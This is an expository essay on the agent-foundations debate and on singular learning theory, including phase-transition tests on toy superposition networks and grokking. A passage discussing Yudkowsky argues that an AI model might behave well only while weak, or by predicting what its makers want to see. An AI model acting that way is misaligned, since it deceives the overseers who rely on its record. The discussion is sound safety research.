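Altair's reply to another commenter, Nate Showell, makes his position less clear. Showell had compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter can't be reached by experiment. Altair answered that he was trying to build a theory "that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". If so, current systems must show at least some of the phenomenon. He could reasonably say that they show too little of it to be a good place to start, but then useful experiments exist and he has chosen to do other things first. Cole Wyeth, another theorist in the thread, had already tried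 such an experiment. Wyeth predicted from theory that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data from an idealised universal distribution. He reported that they apparently did, though he called the evidence very loose.

The critic's other objection is that computation may be an unusually lucky case. People found a simple definition that captures their intuitive idea of computation, but nobody has done the same for consciousness or good philosophical method, which people also have intuitive ideas about. In an older exchange on the same question, which the critic quoted, a reader observed that astronomers who expected a simple law of planetary motion were right, even though their first guess, circles, was wrong. Richard Ngo answered that someone who expected an equally simple law of what makes people happy, or what makes startups succeed, might spend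 a long time writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. One success with computation is not enough to show whether a simple definition can capture agency, and Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to Altair, also considered that question open.

### What the history of science supports

The critic claimed that ambitious science without tight feedback loops almost always fails. The commenter aysja answered with counterexamples such as Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Landauer's limit, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. The commenter added that a low success rate is no reason to abandon an approach whose successes are so valuable. The critic replied that scientists had then looked hard at observations to verify, repair or discard these ideas.

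Landauer's limit supports the defenders better than the other examples do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Experimenters first confirmed this directly in 2012, about fifty years later. But Landauer derived the limit from thermodynamics, which physicists had been testing for more than a century. The mathematics of computation, which Altair might offer as a similar foundation for a theory of agents, includes no definition of an agent to start from.

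The list also includes the logic that George Boole published in 1854 as an account of the laws of thought. In the 1930s Claude Shannon showed that it describes electrical switching circuits, and digital computers now depend on it. Boole's elegant theory of thinking found a use after eighty years, but in circuit design, and it is not a good description of how people think. A theory of agency could similarly prove useful in another field without helping with alignment.

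Altair's examples are cosmology and nuclear physics. Cosmologists can't intervene on the universe, but they have telescopes, and the discovery of the cosmic microwave background in the 1960s did much to settle which theory of the universe's origin they accepted. Cosmology therefore supports doing without experiments, but not without new observations. As Altair says, nuclear physicists got the first reactor to work in 1942, but Enrico Fermi's team had already measured how neutrons behaved in a series of smaller piles. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about two and a half times the expected energy because the designers had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute almost nothing. More careful deduction from that assumption would not have corrected their prediction.

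Bagiński gave an example in which measurement came before theory. Biologists had found that an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this from the networks that distribute resources inside the body. Without the measurements, they would not have known there was an exponent to explain.

On this record, aysja is right that people often reach important concepts by thinking. But they usually started from carefully measured facts, and someone usually checked the result. Altair is betting that ordinary life has supplied the facts and that the results can be checked later.

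### Whether there is a middle position

In June 2026 another participant in the debate argued that it makes no sense to say, as many people would, that agent foundations is worth doing but needs more empirical grounding. According to this argument, if agency is like computability, future textbooks will contain a self-contained network of concepts and proofs about it, and the theory needs no experiments, just as computability theory gains nothing from building physical computers. If agency isn't like that, there is no such field to ground, and researchers should direct their experiments at whatever remains once they drop the confused framing. For example, "agency" might lump together unrelated subjects, as a single theory of blue would if it tried to cover lapis lazuli, the sky and the color's symbolism in Romantic poetry. Or the concept could make sense only inside some larger theory, and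 change whenever that theory did.

The argument confuses what a finished theory contains with how people arrive at it. A modern textbook derives probability theory from a few axioms, without data about dice. But the subject grew out of gambling problems in the seventeenth century, and Andrey Kolmogorov published the axioms only in 1933. Observation can also help choose between theories. Mathematicians have several consistent geometries, and no proof can determine which of them describes physical space.

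The proponent of the dilemma grants that experiments could identify which parts of agent foundations are worth pursuing, but counts that work as outside the field. The disagreement is mostly about where the field ends. Altair says his entire purpose is to reduce the risk from AI, and for that purpose somebody has to do the work, whatever they call it. The proponent also mentions a possibility that blurs the dilemma's two options. There may be true and general theorems about agents that are too weak to help with alignment, just as the abstract idea of evolution is of little practical use until biologists add facts about life on Earth.

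Experiments can also help theorists choose between definitions that are each consistent. One theorist might define an agent's goals so that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Another might allow gaps, where the agent has no preference but isn't indifferent either. Suppose an agent has no preference between outcomes A and B, but prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A. If the agent is indifferent between A and B and its preferences are consistent, it must prefer A+ to B. If there is a gap, it may still have no preference between A+ and B. An experimenter could offer choices like these to people and to language models. The results wouldn't refute either theorist's proofs, but they would be evidence about which systems each definition fits. The test needs the bridging assumption that the answers reflect stable preferences and not the wording of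 the question. John Wentworth, who works on natural latents, checks his definitions against ordinary physical systems.

A defender could reply that a definition is meant as a specification for engineers, not a description of existing systems. In a comment on his agenda, Altair says he is trying to work out which AIs people should build, and hopes to affect what real agents will be like. This is a fair reply, and computer engineers did build machines to fit an abstract model. But whether anyone can build a competitive AI to a given specification, and whether the result meets it, are also questions for experiment.

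### What past behaviour can show

Some defenders of theory complain that their opponents infer too much from the data they have. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a company called Ponzi Pyramid, whose past investors got back 144 percent of their money after two years. The spokesperson predicts that the next investors will too, calls this prediction purely empirical, and dismisses all doubts as theory. The Epistemologist, another character, replies that the step from past payments to future ones is also a theory. The payments could come from an honest manager who earns 20 percent a year, or from a fraudster who pays old investors with new investors' money.

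The spokesperson's evidence is weak. Suppose an honest manager always pays and a fraudster pays each round of investors with 95 percent probability. Ten successful rounds multiply the odds of fraud by 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6. Someone who initially thought fraud 50 percent likely would still think it about 37 percent likely.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI model might behave well because it is too weak to do anything else, or because it can predict what its makers want to see, and that these can look the same from outside. A long record of good behaviour by early models is therefore poor evidence about a superintelligence. He also objects to treating the more easily refuted claim as the more scientific one. A single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, yet that is no reason to believe the coin always lands heads.

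Readers disagreed about whether anyone makes the spokesperson's argument. One reviewer said it had been going around in public debate, while another had looked for people making it in 2024 and found none. The logical point holds either way, but it gives little support to the view that theorists can do without new data. Yudkowsky's Epistemologist describes gathering more data and making further predictions as part of the virtue of empiricism. The investors in the story also need better data. An auditor with access to the company's books could tell the honest manager from the fraudster far sooner than investors could by watching ten more rounds of payments. Theory helps here because someone who knows how such frauds work will think of asking for the books. The equivalent for AI would be an experiment that looks for the hidden difference, for example inside the network, instead of another tally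 of good behaviour.

### Proof in place of experiment

Proof appeals to people who worry about future AI because it covers cases that nobody can observe yet. A theorem about every agent that meets certain conditions also applies to an agent built in ten years, whereas an experimenter can test only a sample. The founders of Resolution write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which directions of automated research are promising. When it announced a $160 million grant in 2026, Resolution added that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than empirical work aimed at better scores on a metric. The figure of a thousand is rhetorical, but the reasoning is sensible because AI systems can generate research faster than people can judge it, and a proof checker rejects invalid arguments automatically.

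Mathematics provides feedback of its own. John Wentworth and David Lorell believed they had proved a theorem about natural latents until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. Roughly, the theorem states that if a natural latent involving randomness exists, so does a deterministic one whose error is at most a constant times larger. In 2026 Lorell spent about a month on the problem with AI models and obtained a proof with a constant of 1,771 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other people, also using AI, soon reduced the constant to below 7. Numerical tests had suggested that its true value was about 1.84, but a computer-assisted proof corrected them by showing that it is above 2.

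The same episode shows that a proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. One contributor used AI to extend the result to any number of observed variables, and later noticed that the proof covered a weaker definition of a natural latent than the intended one. Lean had accepted the proof because it was valid for that weaker definition, and the contributor then fixed the mistake. Lorell's original theorem was better protected against this kind of error because another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean without AI, and the new proof carried over with a little extra code. The contributor who extended the result admitted to using a great many tokens on a problem they didn't think was particularly important for the wider research on natural abstractions. When AI makes proofs easy to produce, researchers may choose questions because an AI can settle them.

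*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes a similar project closer to the centre of agent foundations. The researcher and a collaborator, Anson Berns, spent two months using AI to study trust between logical inductors, which are reasoners that follow MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. One inductor can stand for human science and another for an improving AI, and they studied when the humans can justifiably trust the AI. The researcher had Claude verify everything in Lean but had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. Instead, the researcher questioned AI models about whether the Lean versions matched the English ones. Several times, this exposed big gaps between the claim and what Lean had verified.

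Even with those gaps closed, the written explanation must match the researcher's intuition, and the intuition must match reality. The researcher lists several shortcomings of the model of trust, including that it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. Lean can't check whether a model is good, and someone can often rescue a failing argument by adding an assumption. Impressive mathematics used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject. AI has weakened that evidence, so readers have to examine the definitions themselves. The researcher could not say with confidence that AI had sped up the work.

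Altair describes theorems as conditional tools, whose conclusions hold to the extent that an abstraction models the situation well. AI has made it much easier to prove that a conclusion follows from an abstraction, but has so far done less to show that the abstraction fits or to find a better one. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a theorist who works with Lorell reports that AI models are good at finding known facts and can sometimes complete a technically dense proof, but are almost always useless for anything novel. This may already be out of date, since the question dates from March and a later reply described the usefulness of newer models as undecided. Gillen, whose team joined Resolution partly to try speeding up its work with AI, is also unsure how much AI will help. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be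 the hardest part of mathematics.

The theorist who found AI useless for novel ideas also found that it writes simple empirical tests well, and that these mostly test what the team asked for. This makes it easier to try an unfinished definition on a real system, which weakens one reason for waiting until the theory is complete.

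## How singular learning theory predicts phase transitions, and the first test

Alex Altair says he does not yet have a theory that makes strong claims. Singular learning theory (SLT), by contrast, was producing numerical predictions before anyone in alignment took an interest in it. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over more than twenty years as a branch of Bayesian statistics. Its definitions involve parameters, data and probabilities but no goals or decisions, so it is a theory of learning rather than agency.

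Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that at first he saw no use for singular learning theory in alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had written to ask him about it. The alignment papers that made most sense to Murfet as a mathematician were by theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, and their work seemed far from statistical learning theory. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment. By mid-2023 he had preliminary ideas for studying how structure forms inside networks during training, by analogy with how biologists study embryo development.

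### Why it appealed to alignment researchers

Developers align current models mostly by changing the training data. They add chosen examples or people's ratings of answers, and the training algorithm finds parameters that fit. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody understands how the data shapes the structure inside a network, or how that structure produces its behaviour on new inputs. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on other kinds of input. Tests that resemble the training data can't detect this difference.

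A network may learn a simpler solution instead of a more accurate one. Suppose developers write thousands of pages of specifications, and aligned behaviour fits them best, but a much simpler, cruder rule fits nearly as well. If learning favours simplicity strongly enough, the network will learn the cruder rule. Murfet connects this to Nate Soares's worry that a system's capabilities will hold up better than its alignment when circumstances change. Arithmetic explains much of the world, so a network may learn it more deeply than the behaviour its developers add at the end of training.

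SLT also bears on a gap in the power-seeking theorems, which count possible goals without showing how often training produces each one. It offers a way to weight the possible solutions by how well they fit the data and how much of parameter space lies close to them. Someone would still have to work out which solutions are aligned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from, whereas the main theorems of SLT assume independent data points from a fixed source.

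### What makes a neural network singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the predictions. A straight line fitted to points on a graph is regular, because a different slope or height always gives a different line. As data accumulate, a regular model's posterior (the probability a Bayesian learner assigns to each setting of the parameters) approaches a bell curve that narrows around one setting.

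*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters always produce different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Neural networks fail both. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Statisticians could factor out this freedom if it were the only one, but the amount of freedom varies across the space of possible weights. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights, since nothing it computes reaches the output.

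For example, if a model multiplies its input by a × b and the right answer is always zero, the model is perfect whenever a or b is zero. These solutions form two lines that cross where both numbers are zero. At the crossing, changing either number alone keeps the answer right, but changing both makes it wrong. A bell-shaped distribution can't fit this cross shape, so the classical theorems don't apply there.

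*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) describes a problem that singular models pose for alignment. In a regular model each parameter has a definite role, so an engineer can inspect the parameters to find out why the model gave a certain answer. In a singular model many different parameter values can produce the same behaviour, and inspecting them may not show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

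### The local learning coefficient

SLT measures the complexity of a solution by the volume of nearby parameters that are almost as good. Let w* be a point where the loss, the average error on data from the true source, is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters around w* whose loss is higher by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In some cases the formula has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.

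Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each. For w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the perfect solutions again form a cross, and the area around it with loss below ε shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000, but the area around the cross by a factor of only 10.

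A low LLC therefore means a simple solution, whose parameters need little precision. Halving an already small error requires specifying the parameters with more bits, and the number of extra bits is about equal to the LLC. In a regular model with d parameters, the LLC is d/2 at every minimum, so it can't distinguish solutions. In a singular model, it is often lower than d/2 and differs between solutions. When the loss looks locally like a sum of k squares, the LLC is k/2. For example, if a network has ten parameters but its loss near some solution depends on only eight of them in this way, the LLC there is 4.

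Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the trained parameters. Their sampler takes gradient steps with random noise and a pull back towards w*, and they record how much the loss rises. With n data points and β = 1/log n, the estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

This works because, if the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss in such a sample is λ/(nβ). Disturbing a simple solution hardly raises its loss, so its estimated LLC is low. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and a known true LLC. They found it accurate up to 100 million parameters.

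Murfet, a co-author, told Filan that he had been extremely pessimistic about estimating the LLC at that scale. He still has "basically no idea" whether the values are right for language models, and trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers an alternative that measures local volume from far fewer samples.

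### Why more data changes the favoured solution

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, φ(w), which assigns a probability density to each parameter setting w before any data arrive. After n data points with average loss Lₙ(w), it gives each setting the weight e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w). Adding up these weights over a region of parameter space gives Z, which is proportional to the region's share of the posterior. The region's free energy is F = −log Z (all logarithms here are natural), so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior.

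The volume law leads to a formula for F. Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Every weight then contains the factor e^(−nL), multiplied by a second factor that depends on how far the loss exceeds L. This second factor is close to 1 when the excess is well below 1/n, and it falls quickly towards zero when the excess is larger. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of parameters with an excess below 1/n, and by the volume law that volume is about c × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

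F ≈ nL + λ log n

plus terms that grow more slowly or stay constant, including one from the prior. A full proof also has to deal with the randomness of the data and with the complicated shapes that singular solutions can have. Watanabe handled the shapes with a theorem from algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities. He also had to assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that near each point a power series describes it exactly.

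Now take two regions, where A is simpler and B is more accurate. Setting their free energies equal shows that the two hold the same share of the posterior when

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

The left-hand side grows with n once n is 3 or more. A holds more of the posterior until n reaches the crossover point, after which B does. This is because the penalty for A's extra error grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for B's extra complexity grows only as log n.

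In an invented example, region A has loss 0.10 and LLC 2, and region B has loss 0.05 and LLC 5. Their free energies are equal when 0.05n = 3 log n, at n ≈ 352.

| Data points | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Which region holds more of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 28.0 | A, by about 6,700 to 1 |
| 300 | 41.4 | 43.5 | A, by about 8 to 1 |
| 352 | 46.9 | 46.9 | Neither |
| 400 | 52.0 | 50.0 | B, by about 8 to 1 |
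| 500 | 62.4 | 56.1 | B, by about 580 to 1 |

The posterior's weight moves from one region to the other, mostly within about a hundred data points, without passing gradually through the parameters between A and B. This is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense. Watanabe warns that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same calculation to a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. The misaligned solution can hold most of the posterior until there is enough data to favour the aligned one, even though the data specify aligned behaviour perfectly. A perfect specification may therefore not be enough, but the calculation assumes that aligned solutions are more complex. The researchers support this assumption by arguing that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, which is plausible, but nobody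 has measured the LLC of an aligned solution.

The formula is also only an approximation that improves as n grows, while a transition happens at a particular n. Murfet told Filan that the smaller terms are mostly unknown and could in principle prevent the transitions. His group had doubted that transitions would appear even in toy systems.

### A network small enough to calculate

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran the first test with ties to alignment research in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They needed a network simple enough to work out its losses and LLCs mathematically, so they chose one that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

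The network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a table of numbers with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases, making 18 parameters in all. Each input x has a single nonzero entry, in a random position and with a value drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

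Each input has a column in W, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points where the arrows reach the corners of a regular polygon. At a critical point the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so gradient descent slows down or stops. In the 6-gon, every input has its own arrow. In the 5-gon, five inputs have arrows and the network ignores the sixth. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the network always outputs the ignored input's average value, 1/12. A minus sign marks a corner whose bias is so negative that the corresponding output is always zero. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of these critical points.

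| Solution | Loss | LLC from theory | LLC estimated by sampling (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

For these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 such directions out of 18, and its LLC is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, which frees three more parameters and leaves 14 directions, for an LLC of 7. The sampling estimates are somewhat high, but they are correctly lowest for the 5-gon, the simplest of the three.

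### The switch from five sides to six

The 6-gon is more accurate than the 5-gon but also more complex, so SLT predicts a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as the amount of data grows. Using only the two main terms of the formula, the predicted switch is at about 445 data points. Chen and colleagues also included a constant from the prior, a bell curve centred on zero that makes large parameters less probable. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so this constant adds about 2.75 to its free energy relative to the 5-gon and moves the predicted switch to 601 data points.

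They measured the actual posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves through parameter space and spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. For each value of n they generated 10 datasets. On each dataset they ran six chains of 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500 and kept every tenth step, for a total of 3,000 samples. They classified each sample by counting the corners of the outline around its arrows and the number of positive biases. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 data points.

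Smaller versions of the network also behaved as predicted. With five inputs, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. The 4⁺-gon never became the most common solution, although it has a lower loss than the plain 4-gon. With four inputs, the 4-gon reconstructs everything perfectly, so the theory predicts that it holds most of the posterior at every n. It did. A theory that predicted a transition everywhere would have got these cases wrong.

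The comparison works only over a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400 data points, the posterior is so spread out that many samples don't clearly belong to any polygon, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the results there. At 4,000, the chains got stuck near their starting points. Within the usable range, the switch is also more gradual than "jump" suggests. By their formula, the 5-gon should be about six times as probable as the 6-gon at n = 500 and about one-sixth as probable at n = 700.

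The match between the predicted 601 and the measured range of 600 to 700 is impressive, but it depends on constant terms that Chen and colleagues say are not well understood. They assumed that the prior contributes most to these terms. The assumption is reasonable and they didn't fit it to the curve, but without it the prediction is about 150 data points too low. The paper presents the prediction and the measurement together, so the prediction wasn't published in advance. The paper's probability model also contains a factor of one half that the listed losses omit. Including it would move the predicted switch to about 1,300, so the sampler probably used the full squared error.

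The experiment also barely tested the most distinctive part of Watanabe's theory, its use of algebraic geometry to handle complicated singularities. At the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the free directions are smooth and easy to count, and Chen and colleagues note that simpler mathematics gives the same free-energy formula there. The 4-gons are harder to handle, but the loss isn't analytic at those points, so one of the theorem's assumptions fails. For six inputs, Chen and colleagues had to estimate the 4-gons' LLCs instead of calculating them exactly. The experiment is good evidence that a trade-off between accuracy and complexity governs this posterior at a few hundred data points, but weaker evidence for SLT over a simpler theory that counts free parameters.

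### What happened in ordinary training

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, starts from one setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on a small batch of data. Chen and colleagues used it to train the six-input network on 1,000 data points, with batches of 20, a learning rate of 0.005 and 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run near a 4-gon, with a little random noise, to make the network more likely to pass through several high-loss solutions. They tried 30 random seeds. The main text shows one run with a transition, and the appendix shows seven more.

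In these runs the loss stayed level, dropped suddenly, and then levelled off again. Each plateau matched a polygon in the catalogue. The longest reported sequence went from a 4-gon with two positive biases and one dead corner to the 4⁺-gon (loss 0.104), then to the 5-gon (0.069), and then to the 5⁺-gon (0.062). The other sequences moved between different kinds of 4-gon. The estimated LLC also changed in steps, rising at every transition as the loss fell.

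In another experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes. The plateaus were again at the losses of known polygons, and solutions with lower loss generally had higher estimated LLCs.

For some of the simplest solutions, the method gave negative estimates, although a true LLC is never negative. The sampler had left the region it was supposed to measure and entered one with lower loss. When Chen and colleagues chose the step size separately for each group of solutions and discarded the chains that had escaped, the negative values disappeared and the ordering remained. They could do this because they already had a list of the solutions. No one has such a list for a large network, so an unexpected LLC estimate could reflect either the network or the sampler.

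### Posterior transitions and training transitions

The derivation from SLT covers only the posterior. The posterior's transitions happen as the number of data points n grows, and at each n it is a distribution over all parameter settings. In training, the dataset usually stays the same size and a single parameter setting moves step by step. Polygons appear in both because both depend on the critical points of the same loss, but the same transitions need not occur. A network can't easily move from one solution to another if they are far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss, even when the posterior strongly favours the second.

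In the main test case, the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon was the clearest transition in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in training. They suggest that it may have a low probability of occurring at each training step.

Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis therefore runs in one direction only. It is the conjecture that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two at some number of data points, n. The posterior can have other transitions that never occur in training. The hypothesis would be false if training moved to a solution with a lower loss, a lower LLC and a lower constant term, because the new solution would then hold more of the posterior at every n and the posterior could not switch. They found no such case, but the result was inconclusive for two transitions among the 4-gons, because the predicted switch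 came at such a small n that slight errors in the LLC or the constant could remove it.

Researchers had already found that deep linear networks tend to learn simple approximations first and add complexity later. A fall in loss alongside a rise in complexity was therefore not very surprising even without SLT, which limits how much this supports the hypothesis. If successive training transitions follow the same order as those in the posterior, the hypothesis has the more specific consequence that each transition should reduce the loss by less, per unit of added LLC, than the one before. The step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon reduced the loss by about 0.018 per unit, and the step to the 5⁺-gon by about 0.005. The other sequences also fitted this pattern.

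The numbers also rule out a simple version of the link, in which training just follows the posterior for its dataset. The free-energy formula predicts that the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon only at about 1,600 data points, yet the network made that transition with 1,000. If the analogy holds, later training steps must somehow correspond to larger values of n, but nobody has derived how. Murfet told Filan that the step from the posterior to gradient descent has no rigorous justification so far. He expects this to matter less if LLC estimates keep matching changes that researchers can detect inside networks by other means. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on transformers, the type of network behind language models, as a sign that the pattern extends beyond the toy model.

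The result made Watanabe's theory more useful to alignment researchers by giving them a conjecture about training that they could test on other networks, though it did not change his theorem. A failure would have been harder to learn from, because Chen and colleagues could have blamed the constant term, the sampler or the use of a large-n formula at small n.

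## Later tests of singular learning theory

The free-energy formula gives the amount of data at which a Bayesian learner should switch solutions, but not the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues saw several transitions during training and did not try to predict when they would happen. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict the timing of transitions with a rule borrowed from chemistry.

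### Predicting how long a transition takes

Lakkapragada proposed that the time a network takes to move between two solutions depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The proposal is an analogy with chemical reactions, in which molecules have to get over an energy barrier. By a law that goes back to Svante Arrhenius in 1889, the typical wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. No theorem in SLT implies Lakkapragada's proposal, so a failed test would be evidence against the analogy but hardly any against Watanabe's theory. The analogy is also loose, because Arrhenius's exponent contains the height of the barrier, not the difference in energy between start and end. Burning wood releases a lot of energy, but wood doesn't catch fire at room temperature because the barrier is too high. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier between two solutions as future work.

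One experiment used grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly learns to generalise. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53 (keeping the remainder after division by 53), using 40 percent of the possible pairs. Only 168 grokked. Among those, a line fitted to the change in free energy and the logarithm of the waiting time sloped downward, as Lakkapragada expected, but it fitted the points poorly. Leaving out the other 332 may have biased the slope, since some of them might have grokked with more training. The slope that the hypothesis predicts is also unclear. Lakkapragada writes that larger drops in free energy should take longer, which gives a downward slope if a drop counts as a negative change, but the printed formula, with a positive constant, gives an upward slope.

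Lakkapragada then trained 60 toy networks of the kind Chen and colleagues had used. These can go through several transitions in one run, so the test needs a definition of a transition. Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve and counted each stretch in which the loss fell by at least a tenth of its total fall. The slope was upward, but a cruder method without smoothing had given a downward one. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive, which seems right, because the sign depended on the detection method.

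*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses SLT only to work out which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, not when training will reach it. Cullen and colleagues studied modular addition in networks whose hidden units square their input. Each unit has d incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so the unit normally adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC. For addition modulo 53, that is 79 per unit. They derived separate formulas for early and late training, and on their account the generalising solution has a lower LLC than the memorising one.

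Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so with enough data a Bayesian learner would favour the one with the lower LLC. It would then be unlikely to memorise first, so the long delay before generalisation must come mostly from how training moves through parameter space. The estimated LLC did track the onset of generalisation, but this shows only that it can detect the transition.

### Comparing estimates with known answers

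All of these tests depend on the accuracy of LLC estimates. Lakkapragada checked some estimates on linear networks that compress 100 numbers into r numbers and expand them again. The two weight matrices contain 200r weights. Inserting an invertible r × r matrix between them and cancelling it with its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so r² of the weights are redundant. The LLC should therefore be half of 200r − r², or 100r − 0.5r². The curve that best fitted the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but coefficients 13 to 14 percent too low. This is a good result because the theory fixed the whole curve in advance, but Lau and colleagues had already validated the estimator on linear networks.

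Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to sets of 500 data points, with inputs between −1 and 1, −0.75 and 0.75, or −0.5 and 0.5. Polynomial regression is a regular model, so its LLC should be about half the degree. The LLC estimates were below this value on every interval, and lowest on the narrowest. Lakkapragada attributes this to the restricted inputs, arguing that they make the model singular because different coefficients can give the same function on an interval.

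That explanation can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. Their difference is zero at infinitely many points, and only the zero polynomial has infinitely many roots. The explanation still fits everything Lakkapragada measured, including the order of the three intervals, because it was proposed after the result. Lakkapragada also concludes from it that models with restricted inputs may generalise better than theory suggests. Without the explanation, the experiment doesn't support this conclusion.

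A likelier cause is that the sampler overlooks directions in which the loss rises very slowly. For a loss that rises quadratically, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the estimate as

½ × the sum over all directions of sμ / (1 + sμ)

where μ is the curvature of the loss in a direction and s depends on the sampler's settings. A direction adds about 1/2 if its curvature is well above 1/s and almost nothing if it is well below. The true LLC counts every direction with any curvature at all. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by less than a millionth, so the sampler treats that coefficient as free. Narrower intervals produce more such coefficients and lower estimates. For degrees of 500 or more there is a further problem, because many different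 polynomials pass through the same 500 points, and the sampler sees only those points.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by rewriting the same polynomials as sums of Legendre polynomials, which have roughly equal influence on the output. The LLC doesn't depend on how the parameters are written, so if the model were singular, the estimates should stay below half the degree. If weak curvature causes the low estimates, they should rise to the theoretical value, at least while there are many more data points than coefficients.

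*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more general version of this worry, which is that with realistic amounts of data the error in the free-energy formula can be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. A nearly flat direction looks completely flat until there is enough data to reveal its slope.

Lakkapragada also estimated the LLC of autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The estimate rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of dimensions in the data. No theory had predicted this relationship, and it still needs an explanation.

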